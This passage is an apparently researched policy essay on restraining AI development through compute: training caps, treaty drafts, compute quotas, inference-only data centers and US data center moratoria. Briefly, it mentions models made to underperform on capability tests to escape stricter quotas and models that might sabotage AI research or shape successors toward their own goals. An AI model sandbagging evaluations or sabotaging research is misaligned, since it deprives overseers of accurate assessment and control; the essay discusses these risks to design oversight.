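After a tenfold improvement, the coalition would have to lower the ban to 10²³ FLOP and the cluster limit to 1.6 H100-equivalents to restore the two-year barrier. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit, but that would restore a barrier of only 146 days. An unmonitored cluster of that size would still need much longer to match the largest known runs. How much the limit protects therefore depends on whether danger begins near 10²⁴ FLOP or near the current frontier.

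The example also assumes the owner has only one cluster. Ten hidden clusters working together without losing efficiency could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days even with the original methods, which is one reason the draft restricts research on distributed training.

### Higher and simpler caps

An earlier treaty draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil also bans AI above 10²⁴ FLOP, and requires safeguards from 10²¹. But it prohibits possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them. If it came into force now, companies would have to withdraw many existing models, which the later draft lets them keep. Miotti and Wasil expected a fixed limit to become outdated, so they provided for a conference at least once a year to review it. If methods improve threefold a year, a limit that is right at one conference would be three times too loose by the next one a year later.

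Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, would set the ban a thousand times higher. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation behind any model's output. It would also limit how fast a model may run to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

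Aguirre's ceiling on total FLOP is about twice the size of Grok 4's training run, so it would allow the largest models known in mid-2026 and stop growth soon afterwards. Aguirre intends it mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and concedes that it is unlikely to prevent systems powerful enough to disrupt society. Strict legal liability and licences would cover those systems. Aguirre also suggests that chips could enforce a limit on cluster size by connecting only to chips on an approved list.

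The large gap between these proposals is typical. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that only four specified thresholds. Those four would ban training starting at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷ FLOP. One of the two 10²⁷ proposals, a later plan by Miotti and other colleagues, also sets a speed limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At that speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years, so in practice the speed limit would matter first.

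In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* (2026), the investor Albert Wenger calls for a much simpler rule, under which the United States and China would agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centers they may build. Other countries could join and be allowed to build more to serve their own populations. Wenger doesn't suggest a figure. The plan's advantages are that large data centers are visible from space and that two governments could negotiate a single number more easily than the definition of a training run.

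Wenger expects even this coarse limit to cause a significant delay, because self-improving AI would depend heavily on adding massive amounts of computing capacity. That is plausible if better methods require more experiments, but much less so if they don't. The plan also doesn't restrict existing data centers, where frontier developers could take over capacity that other companies now use.

### Thresholds in current law

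Several laws already contain compute thresholds. The laws below impose duties on developers who cross these thresholds, but don't cap the size of the models they may train.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

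In New York, every developer of such a model must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, one at New York's threshold costs around $100 million, so even the higher fine is only about 3% of the cost of the run.

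The United States briefly had a federal threshold too. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports on training runs above a set size and on clusters with high-speed networking that were faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes. Aguirre's ceiling on speed is also 10²⁰ operations per second, but it would prohibit anything faster rather than require a report.

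| Training compute | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | Mandatory safeguards (Miotti and Wasil) |
| 10²² FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban (Scher and colleagues; Miotti and Wasil) |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Legal duties in the EU; reporting (Aguirre) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Legal duties in California and New York |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban (Aguirre) |

The strictest proposals would ban training runs at a hundredth of the size at which New York starts to require reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports the states' approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

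A fixed threshold also has different effects over time in the two kinds of law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU's threshold stays the same while the compute used in frontier training runs doubles about every six months. More models therefore cross it each year and become subject to the duties. Under a cap, no model may cross the threshold, but models below it still become more capable as methods improve.

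### Compute as a proxy for danger

Critics object that a cap on compute restricts the wrong thing. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the AI company Cohere, argues that compute does not determine what a model can do, and that capability alone does not determine how much risk it creates. Data and inference also affect capability, and a small model built for virology could be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements.

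The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts most of this and says it would rather limit capabilities directly. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one, whereas developers can estimate compute beforehand. The institute also expects compute to track capability better under its agreement than it does today, because the limits on research would slow the other sources of progress.

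This is a good argument for using compute as a limit, but it doesn't establish what the limit should be. Scaling laws predict how a model's performance improves with compute, assuming that methods and data stay the same. They measure performance by statistical error, which is hard to translate into dangerous abilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and calls its own threshold a gamble. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues for braking hard. Someone who doubts that the danger is close will find a limit below today's frontier much harder to accept.

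### Why the cap would have to keep falling

A fixed cap becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. If training efficiency tripled each year, results that now take 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²² after about four years, or after two years if it improved tenfold annually. Developers could then train, without approval, models as capable as those the draft agreement now bans, unless the coalition had lowered both thresholds.

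Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Better chips add to the problem because, as Aguirre points out, a fixed limit on speed would apply to ever smaller clusters, and eventually to individual processors.

Each reduction in the cap makes it harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that investigators can still find most data centers of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. At the speed assumed in the worked example, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. A data center far larger than the proposed rules allow might therefore break the ban within days of starting work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that inspectors probably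 could not monitor clusters of 16 H100s reliably.

The draft by Scher and colleagues proposes restricting research. Without such restrictions, they argue, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable. They think the restrictions could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Yet a small group working on a new kind of AI might need only ordinary hardware, and would be hard to detect. A low cap could itself limit some research, because it would block the large runs that some new methods may need, but it would do less to stop improvements in data.

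The hard cap depends heavily on the limits on research, which have little to do with hardware. If those limits failed, the thresholds in the draft could lose most of their effect within a few years.

### Incumbents and useful work

A cap could also protect the companies that are already ahead. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. Their draft would let the owners keep using these models but forbid newcomers to train similar ones. It would also give the United States and China vetoes and prevent countries outside the agreement from buying AI chips.

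A cap would leave newcomers some room to compete, because many existing models are freely downloadable and could be trained further within the limit. The leading companies would also lose the most, since they could no longer use their huge clusters to train better models. Scher and colleagues add that an unrestricted race could concentrate power far more, leaving as few as one to ten people in control of superintelligence. These arguments are weaker for the best closed models, whose owners would keep a lead that nobody could lawfully challenge. Miotti and Wasil's ban on use would remove that advantage, but only by taking the models away from customers. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would entrench the leaders less, because it would bind the largest developers first and leave smaller ones room to catch up.

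A low cap would also forbid a lot of useful work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute grants that too low a threshold "would leave a huge amount of value on the table." Its draft therefore lets the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe. Wenger thinks the loss would be modest in any case, because businesses are years away from making full use of the models they already have.

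Exceptions help most for single-purpose systems. They are harder to grant for a general-purpose model, which might assist with medical research and AI research equally well. For work that needs a general-purpose model, the draft relies on people continuing to use existing ones. Scher and colleagues considered this safe because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to contribute substantially to building superintelligence. They warned that once AI could automate much of its own development, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Google DeepMind now attributes part of its recent gains to AI's help with development, so an agreement that restricts only training may already be too narrow.

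## Can a limit restrain development but leave inference free?

Developers earn their revenue by running existing models, which also gives the public most of the benefits of AI. R&D compute produces the stronger models that some people want to delay. A rule that restricted only R&D would have little effect on customers at first, and might meet less resistance than a cap on all capacity. But the same chips can switch between the two kinds of work, so a regulator needs a way to tell development from use.

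### How the workloads differ

Training at large scale needs far more communication between chips than inference does. Many copies of the model process different data at the same time, and after every step they exchange gradients, the corrections each copy calculated for the model's parameters. During inference, the copies answer separate requests and don't need to exchange anything.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much data chips must send during training and inference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients takes up 1.34 terabytes. If a training step lasts ten seconds, the chips that hold one copy of the model must send about 134 gigabytes per second and receive the same amount. For inference, a group of 72 chips that each produce 10,000 tokens per second sends only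 about 1.4 megabytes per second, roughly a hundred-thousandth as much.

They then measured the traffic between two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training moved 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, while text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes per second and image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second would therefore have allowed all the inference, apart from initially loading the model. At that speed, sending one set of DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take 15 days.

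Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a method that lets each server train alone for hundreds of steps before the servers combine their results. DiLoCo cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but each exchange still caused a burst of at least 150 megabytes per second. Four chips are a poor model of a production cluster, though, and better methods of distributed training could narrow the gap.

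Memory use is a weaker clue to whether chips are being used for training or inference. A common training setup stores about 16 bytes per parameter, because it keeps gradients and other values used to update the model, while inference needs one or two. But inference also uses memory for the text it is processing, and a developer can reduce the memory needed on each chip by spreading either workload over more chips.

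Training and inference also differ in duration and scale. A training run occupies the same chips for weeks or months, while most customer requests take seconds or minutes. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that frontier training would need 5-gigawatt data centers by 2028, while inference would use a broad network of sites. But a site's size does not determine its use. A giant data center can serve customers just as well, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fiber.

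### Data centers that can only run models

Because training depends on fast links between chips, engineers could alter a data center so that it can run models but not easily train them. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, includes this inference-only retrofit. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), each country would move its chips to data centers that the other could audit. Companies could still train and sell AI there, up to a capability limit that the two governments would raise together.

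The retrofit would remove the fast network between racks of chips and limit traffic on the slower network that carries questions and answers. Its main advantage is that the chips could stay on during a pause. The AI Futures Project thinks that without such preparation, countries might have to temporarily shut down most of their AI chips to convince each other that they had stopped training.

The cost of verification looks small compared with that of the data centers. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, put the first verification hardware at less than $10 billion and report that verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. But the technology is not ready. Astral Codex Ten estimates that it needs one to two years of work, and nacicankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, calls for an inference-only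 retrofit as the first demonstration.

### Development that consists of inference

A retrofit would block conventional pre-training, but a growing part of AI development looks much like serving customers:

- **Reinforcement learning.** Most of the computation goes into the model's attempts at tasks, which are inference, and only a small part into updating the model afterwards. A developer could generate the attempts in retrofitted data centers and do the updates on a small ordinary cluster elsewhere. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether limits on communication would stop this, or stop methods such as LoRA, which train only a small fraction of a model's parameters.
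- **Generated training data.** An existing model writes problems, solutions or explanations, and the developer uses them to train the next one. The chips do the same work as they would for a customer who had asked for the same text.
- **AI agents doing AI research.** Agents write code, run experiments and analyse the results. As OpenAI's internal coding shows, this use can grow very quickly.

The most serious problem for a rule that leaves all inference unrestricted is AI research done by agents. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could rapidly improve methods through inference alone. Since a few chips are enough to run such a model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters. Barnett therefore considers it much cheaper to prevent the training of dangerous models than to control their use afterwards.

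Regulators therefore can't reliably tell what a computation is for from the kind of computation it is. They could instead follow felipecalerof's suggestion and count as R&D any computation that a company controls or pays for and whose results help its R&D in some way. This would cover generating training data and running research agents, but an agent that does the company's accounts would be harder to classify.

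### A quota for outside customers

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, separates inference for outside customers from everything a company does for itself. Its main proposal would require a frontier developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave 5% for all other R&D, including training runs, experiments and the agents that assist with them. Because internal inference would count towards the 5%, nobody would have to distinguish it from training.

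A developer could still try to do research through its customers. For example, another company could buy access to a model, generate training data with it and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on data from their customers. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check that supposed customer inference was genuine.

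The 25% safety quota raises a different problem. Much research improves both safety and capability, and a regulator knows less about the work than the company does. The AI Futures Project would rely on companies publishing their results instead of asking auditors to tell the two apart. A company that used its safety quota to build better models would pay for all the compute but share the benefits with every competitor.

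Requiring publication could also make the safety work less relevant to real models, because researchers may avoid the company's best code and methods if they would have to reveal them. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a quota of about 5%, small enough that it would do little damage even if companies used all of it on capability. Companies would publish their results but could withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design. If the arrangement worked, the government could raise the quota to 25%.

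The simplest version sets the customer share at 100%. Companies could not train frontier models and would have to leave idle any chips that customers did not need, so this amounts to a pause. The AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap until the government can enforce a finer rule. It points out that companies might generate large amounts of data for later use, and that engineers could keep making inference more efficient. A milder version in the interview by Rodriguez and Cox would reserve 80% of compute for customers and allow 20% for R&D.

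### One developer's budget

Suppose a developer has one million H100-equivalents and divides them equally between customers and R&D. At 40% utilisation, the chips together perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year. For simplicity, the example assumes that the developer published no safety research before the rule.

| Use | Before (H100e) | After (H100e) | FLOP per year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 500,000 | 700,000 | 8.8 × 10²⁷ |
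| Published safety research | 0 | 250,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |
| All other R&D | 500,000 | 50,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁶ |

The rule increases the capacity available to customers by 40% and cuts the capacity for the developer's own R&D by 90%. A training run the size of Grok 4's would have taken about 8% of the yearly R&D budget before the rule and takes 79% after it, leaving little for the experiments that improve methods. Revenue could rise, but only if customers want the extra capacity.

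The AI Futures Project simulated the 70/25/5 rule with its own forecasting model, using the median assumptions of two team members. In the simulation, the rule starts once AI has fully automated software engineering. The project assumed that all of the 5% goes to improving capability and that the published safety research contributes as much to capability as another 5% would. The second assumption halves the cut in the example, from tenfold to fivefold.

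In this simulation, progress slows mostly at relatively low capability levels. The AI Futures Project would prefer to gain time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and AI systems can contribute more to safety research. It therefore thinks a well-run limit on assessed risk would work better than a constant percentage. Under a risk limit, companies could advance when they had good evidence of safety, but the limit would depend on the judgement of outside assessors, whom companies would try to influence. A company's share of compute is easier to check and leaves less room for favouritism.

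The size of the slowdown depends on how strongly research responds to compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model of research, a tenfold cut in experiments initially slows the improvement of methods to a tenth of its former rate if λ is 1, but only to about a third if λ is 0.5. Still, the quota is harder to work around than a cap on training runs, because a developer cannot replace experiments with AI researchers when both must share the same 5%.

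### How growth erodes a percentage

A percentage rule does not limit the total number of chips. If the developer's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the time until the permitted share equals the old R&D budget is:

t = ln(old share ÷ new share) ÷ ln 2.5

For a fall from 50% to 5%, this gives ln 10 ÷ ln 2.5, or about two and a half years. The table shows how the answer changes with the old R&D share. The 10% column represents the 70/25/5 rule with the assumed contribution from safety research.

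| Old R&D share | New share 5% | New share 10% | New share 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0 years | 1.2 years | 0.4 years |
| 50% | 2.5 years | 1.8 years | 1.0 years |
| 70% | 2.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |

R&D compute would remain at a tenth of what it would have been without the rule, because the unrestricted budget would also have grown. The rule therefore delays the growth of R&D compute by a fixed two and a half years, however long it stays in force. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the 5% could produce a model as capable as the old budget's with a delay of only 1.1 years. The smaller research budget would probably slow that improvement, so the delay is likely to be between 1.1 and 2.5 years.

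The rate of algorithmic progress could recover too. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, that rate eventually depends on how fast experimental compute grows, and a limit set at a constant percentage leaves this growth rate unchanged after the initial cut. To hold R&D compute at its first-year level, the government would have to lower the permitted share from 5% to 2% after one year and to 0.8% after two.

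The AI Futures Project proposes adjusting the percentages based on regular measurements of the best models' capabilities, including models that companies use only internally. Companies might make their models perform badly on the tests to avoid a stricter quota. The project thinks auditors could usually detect this, for instance by training a model further on AI research tasks to see what it can really do.

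A percentage limit also gives companies a reason to keep building. To gain one more chip for unrestricted R&D, a developer must add 20, including 14 to serve customers and five for published safety research. This is expensive if customer demand is weak, but if serving customers is profitable, the 14 may pay for much of the other six. The rule would favour companies that already have large fleets. A company ten times the size of the one in the example could use 500,000 H100-equivalents for R&D, as many as the smaller company had for R&D before the rule. Regulators would also have to decide whether the chips a cloud company rents out count towards its total.

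### A fixed budget for R&D

felipecalerof proposes a cap on the FLOP that each company may spend on R&D in a year, with a tax on amounts just below it. Unlike a percentage, the cap stays the same when a company buys more chips for customers. The government could raise the cap slowly, and let it rise faster for companies that had shown they could manage the risks.

The count would include failed runs and every other activity that benefits R&D. felipecalerof would measure FLOP because limits on spending or on hours of chip use are easier to game. Auditors could roughly check a company's R&D count by subtracting its inference from its total compute, but the check fails if the company labels research as inference. The proposal's backstop, a limit on single training runs, would still apply to a large mislabeled run, but not to thousands of research agents.

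A company could also split into several firms, each with its own allowance, unless the law counted related firms together. Smaller competitors below the cap could catch up, which felipecalerof considers worse for some types of risk. They would benefit from published research and ideas that spread between companies, so a limit on the whole industry's R&D compute might also be necessary.

A percentage limit allows more research at companies with large fleets, while a fixed cap lets smaller developers catch up. The fixed cap also holds back R&D for longer, but companies could move the chips they keep adding for customers to research as soon as the cap ended or enforcement failed.

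Restricting the supply of chips would reduce that risk. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter preferred heavy restrictions on compute supply to Plan A's rapid construction of monitored data centers, and guessed that the restrictions alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. But they would also leave customers with less inference, which the other proposals try to avoid.

### Older models for AI research

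The AI Futures Project also considers a rule that would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would not limit the number of chips or how companies divide them between uses, and companies could sell new models immediately. The public would have access to the most capable models before those models could help build their successors, which would give society more time to respond. The delay would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or shape the next model to serve its own goals.

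METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double every 3.6 months. Nine months is two and a half doublings, so the newest permitted research assistant would handle tasks only about a sixth as long as the newest model could. The faster AI progresses, the wider this gap would be. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, this rule allows faster progress than the compute quotas do when AI is less capable, and slower progress when it is more capable. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate its own development would have less reason to object, because they would expect the rule to change little.

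Enforcement requires auditors to decide whether a particular use of a model counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this, and would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, unless companies exploited those exceptions. Outside customers would be a harder problem, because a competitor or contractor could use a publicly sold model for AI research on the day of its release. To prevent this, auditors would have to examine what customers do with the model, so inference would no longer be entirely free of restraint.

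## What do data center moratoria and licences restrain?

A moratorium on data centers is easier to enforce than rules about how companies use their chips. Officials only have to stop issuing permits and watch for construction, while rules about chip use need auditors who can tell one computation from another. In 2026, moratoria became one of the most common forms of compute restraint in the United States. Most aim to keep electricity bills down and protect water supplies and neighborhoods, and would slow AI only as a side effect. The main exception is a bill in Congress.

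### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act as S. 4214 in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez followed with H.R. 9442 in June. The Act is meant to slow AI development and "give democracy a chance to catch up", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

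The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) sets two alternative tests for an AI data center. A site qualifies if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also qualifies if its power capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it either can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or has liquid cooling for its hardware. Servers containing a total of 16 H100s consume about 20 kilowatts.

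A site can therefore count with less than 20 megawatts, as a five-megawatt site that runs AI models at scale would. A 30-megawatt site full of ordinary air-cooled servers probably would not count, but a large cryptocurrency mine with liquid cooling could, even if it ran no AI. Neighboring or "otherwise connected" sites under common control count as one, which makes it harder to split a big project into small ones.

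From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building or upgrading an AI data center. The bill doesn't define upgrading either, but if the word covers replacing old chips with new ones, the ban would also stop existing sites from getting more computing power from the same electricity supply. Companies could keep using their existing data centers for both training and inference.

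The moratorium has no end date. Congress would first have to pass one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews AI products and approves them as safe before their release;
- workers benefit from AI and robotics, through policies that prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth;
- new data centers create union jobs, receive no subsidies, and neither raise consumers' bills nor harm the environment, and the communities they affect can reject them.

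One of these laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. The conditions are demanding, since it is hard to see how any law could ensure that AI displaces no workers. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting them. Only the first condition deals with dangerous AI, and it applies to products before release, so a company might still use a powerful model internally for AI research without any review.

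The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites and issue subpoenas, and would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center. The reports would have to cover financing, energy, water, noise, wages and much else, but not how many chips a site has or what they compute, which someone trying to slow AI would most want to know.

Another clause would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for other large-scale AI, to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws, so the ban would initially apply to nearly all of them. The sponsors present it as a way to stop a global race. It would also make it harder for companies to move the buildout abroad.

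The bill has little chance in this Congress. LegiScan's legislative record, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), lists 15 sponsors in the House, all Democrats, and no action there beyond referral to committee. Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026) showed no cosponsors for the Senate version. Both versions lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The sponsors could reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, but President Trump favors data centers and could veto it if it passed.

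Even milder federal measures have stalled. The House overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centers the full cost of their electricity (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). In September a Senate Democrat blocked a bipartisan effort to make data centers pay for their demands on the grid (Weaver, *Senate Democrat blocks data center electricity costs bill*, 2026).

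### Statewide pauses

States have gone further than Congress. By June 2026, legislators in 14 states had proposed moratoria, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026), a policy research institute in New York. The bills' thresholds ranged from one megawatt in Virginia to 100 megawatts in Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin, and several had no threshold.

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a data center moratorium. Its bill would have stopped permits for data centers above 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April. Mills supported a temporary moratorium in principle but objected that the bill did not exempt a $550 million project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. Democratic legislators backed the bill almost unanimously, but supporters were well short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto, as Bloomberg Government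 reported in *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium in June, also with a threshold of 20 megawatts, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. On 14 July she issued the narrower Executive Order No. 62, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026) explains in detail. Under the order, the state's environmental department must stop processing discretionary permits, such as those for air, water and wetlands, for data centers that can consume 50 megawatts or more. The order doesn't affect local permits, so a large project that needs only local approval can go ahead. It also doesn't affect applications that the department had already accepted as complete.

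The order also exempts data centers used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The research exemption could be a problem for anyone who wants to slow AI, because a company might argue that it covers a site used for training and experiments, though it clearly doesn't cover one used to answer customers' questions.

Hochul said the pause would last up to a year, but formally it lasts until another state agency finishes a study of data centers' environmental effects. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no deadline for that study in the order, while another firm, Anderson Kill, reads the order as setting one.

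The dispute in New York continues. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* predicted that Hochul would veto the legislature's version by the end of the year. In September she announced new transparency, safety and incident-reporting requirements for developers and operators (Hallum, 2026, *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*). On 2 December a bill with stringent rules for data centers was still on its way to her desk (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

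Texas may matter more because it has much more construction. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott suspended new grid connections for data centers until the grid operator and the utility regulator complete an audit, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' survey *Data Center Legislation* (2026). Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, later asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD calls a de facto moratorium (*Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*).

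More states could follow. The winners of November's elections for governor in Georgia and Maine have called for a pause, as did the winner in Texas before Abbott acted, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

### Towns, counties and the November votes

Most restrictions are local. *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*, from the Georgetown Climate Center, cites a count by the news site Heatmap of more than 530 local laws banning or restricting data centers enacted by August 2026. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved restrictions on future projects by about two to one. *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) described the vote as the first of its kind. In June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, chose a permanent ban.

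On 3 November, voters decided 41 local measures about data centers, and 40 of the results went against data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other Ohio communities banned all data centers.

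Not all of the 40 results are bans. Some votes were only advisory, and a Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. The results still show that opponents of data centers can win almost anywhere the issue is on the ballot, although the places that held votes were probably more hostile to data centers than average.

### Courts and higher governments

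Local moratoria are easy to pass but also fairly easy to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes three early lawsuits. In Texas, where counties generally have no zoning powers, a developer sued Hill County for $100 million, and the county withdrew its moratorium two weeks after adopting it. In North Carolina, a developer argues that a later moratorium cannot take away its right to build a 750-megawatt project, because it already had a zoning permit and spent more than $11 million relying on it. In California, a developer argues that an emergency moratorium requires an immediate threat to public safety, and that local opposition does not qualify.

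State governments can also overrule towns. West Virginia prohibits counties and municipalities from limiting data centers "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Other states could copy the law, but Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) says few are likely to, because data centers are so unpopular.

The federal government has not blocked state moratoria so far. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state and local AI laws that would also have covered limits on data centers, according to the Center for American Progress Action, but the provision did not become law. A December 2025 executive order called for a federal law that would override state AI laws but exempt state rules on data centers. The order also directs agencies to look for funds they could withhold from states with "onerous" AI laws, and that instruction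 has no similar exemption for data center rules.

Congress could probably override the states. A Congressional Research Service report from September, as summarized by Legis1, concludes that Congress could regulate data center construction under its power over interstate commerce, although no court has ruled on the point. Congress could remove state limits or impose a national moratorium, but it could not order state officials to refuse permits, so federal officials would have to enforce the moratorium themselves.

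### What a 20- or 50-megawatt site could train

The thresholds come from concerns about electricity, but the table converts them from megawatts to FLOP to show what they mean for training. It divides total power by 1.2 to account for overheads and assumes hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's.

| Total power | Where the threshold appears | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Time to match Grok 4 |
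|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | Federal bill, Maine's bill, New York legislature's act | 20,000 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 2 years |
| 25 MW | Four Ohio bans | 25,000 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 19 months |
| 50 MW | New York's executive order | 49,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 10 months |
| 100 MW | Bills in Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin | 99,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 5 months |

All four thresholds are far below the size of today's frontier sites, so a moratorium at any of them would stop another site the size of Colossus 2, along with many ordinary data centers. But a site just under a threshold could still do computations that the strictest proposals would ban. A 20-megawatt site would need about 35 hours to complete the 10²⁴ FLOP that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to ban. In New York, a site slightly too small for the executive order to cover could pass the state's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for frontier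 models in two months.

Ten linked 49-megawatt sites could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than three times the compute used to train Grok 4. The federal bill might count them as "otherwise connected", but New York's order applies its threshold to each facility separately. If compute per megawatt keeps growing 40% a year, a single 50-megawatt site built three years from now could perform nearly as much compute in 100 days as Grok 4's training used.

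### Do moratoria reach the frontier?

So far the firmest restrictions are mostly in places where companies do not train frontier models. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, Amazon's largest site is in Indiana, and OpenAI's is in Texas. The New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, about half the power of Colossus 2, while Virginia had 11,275 megawatts. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*, which reports these market figures from the property company Cushman & Wakefield, notes that a pause in a larger market would have mattered much more.

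New York could have become more important, though. Nearly 12 gigawatts of data center projects were waiting for a grid connection there in May 2026, and more than 8 gigawatts of that had joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). That would be enough for about eight sites the size of Colossus 2. Developers often apply for connections they never use, so the order probably blocks much less.

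Texas has both frontier sites and a pause. But Abbott's order applies to new grid connections, so it may not stop a site that generates its own power or already has a connection.

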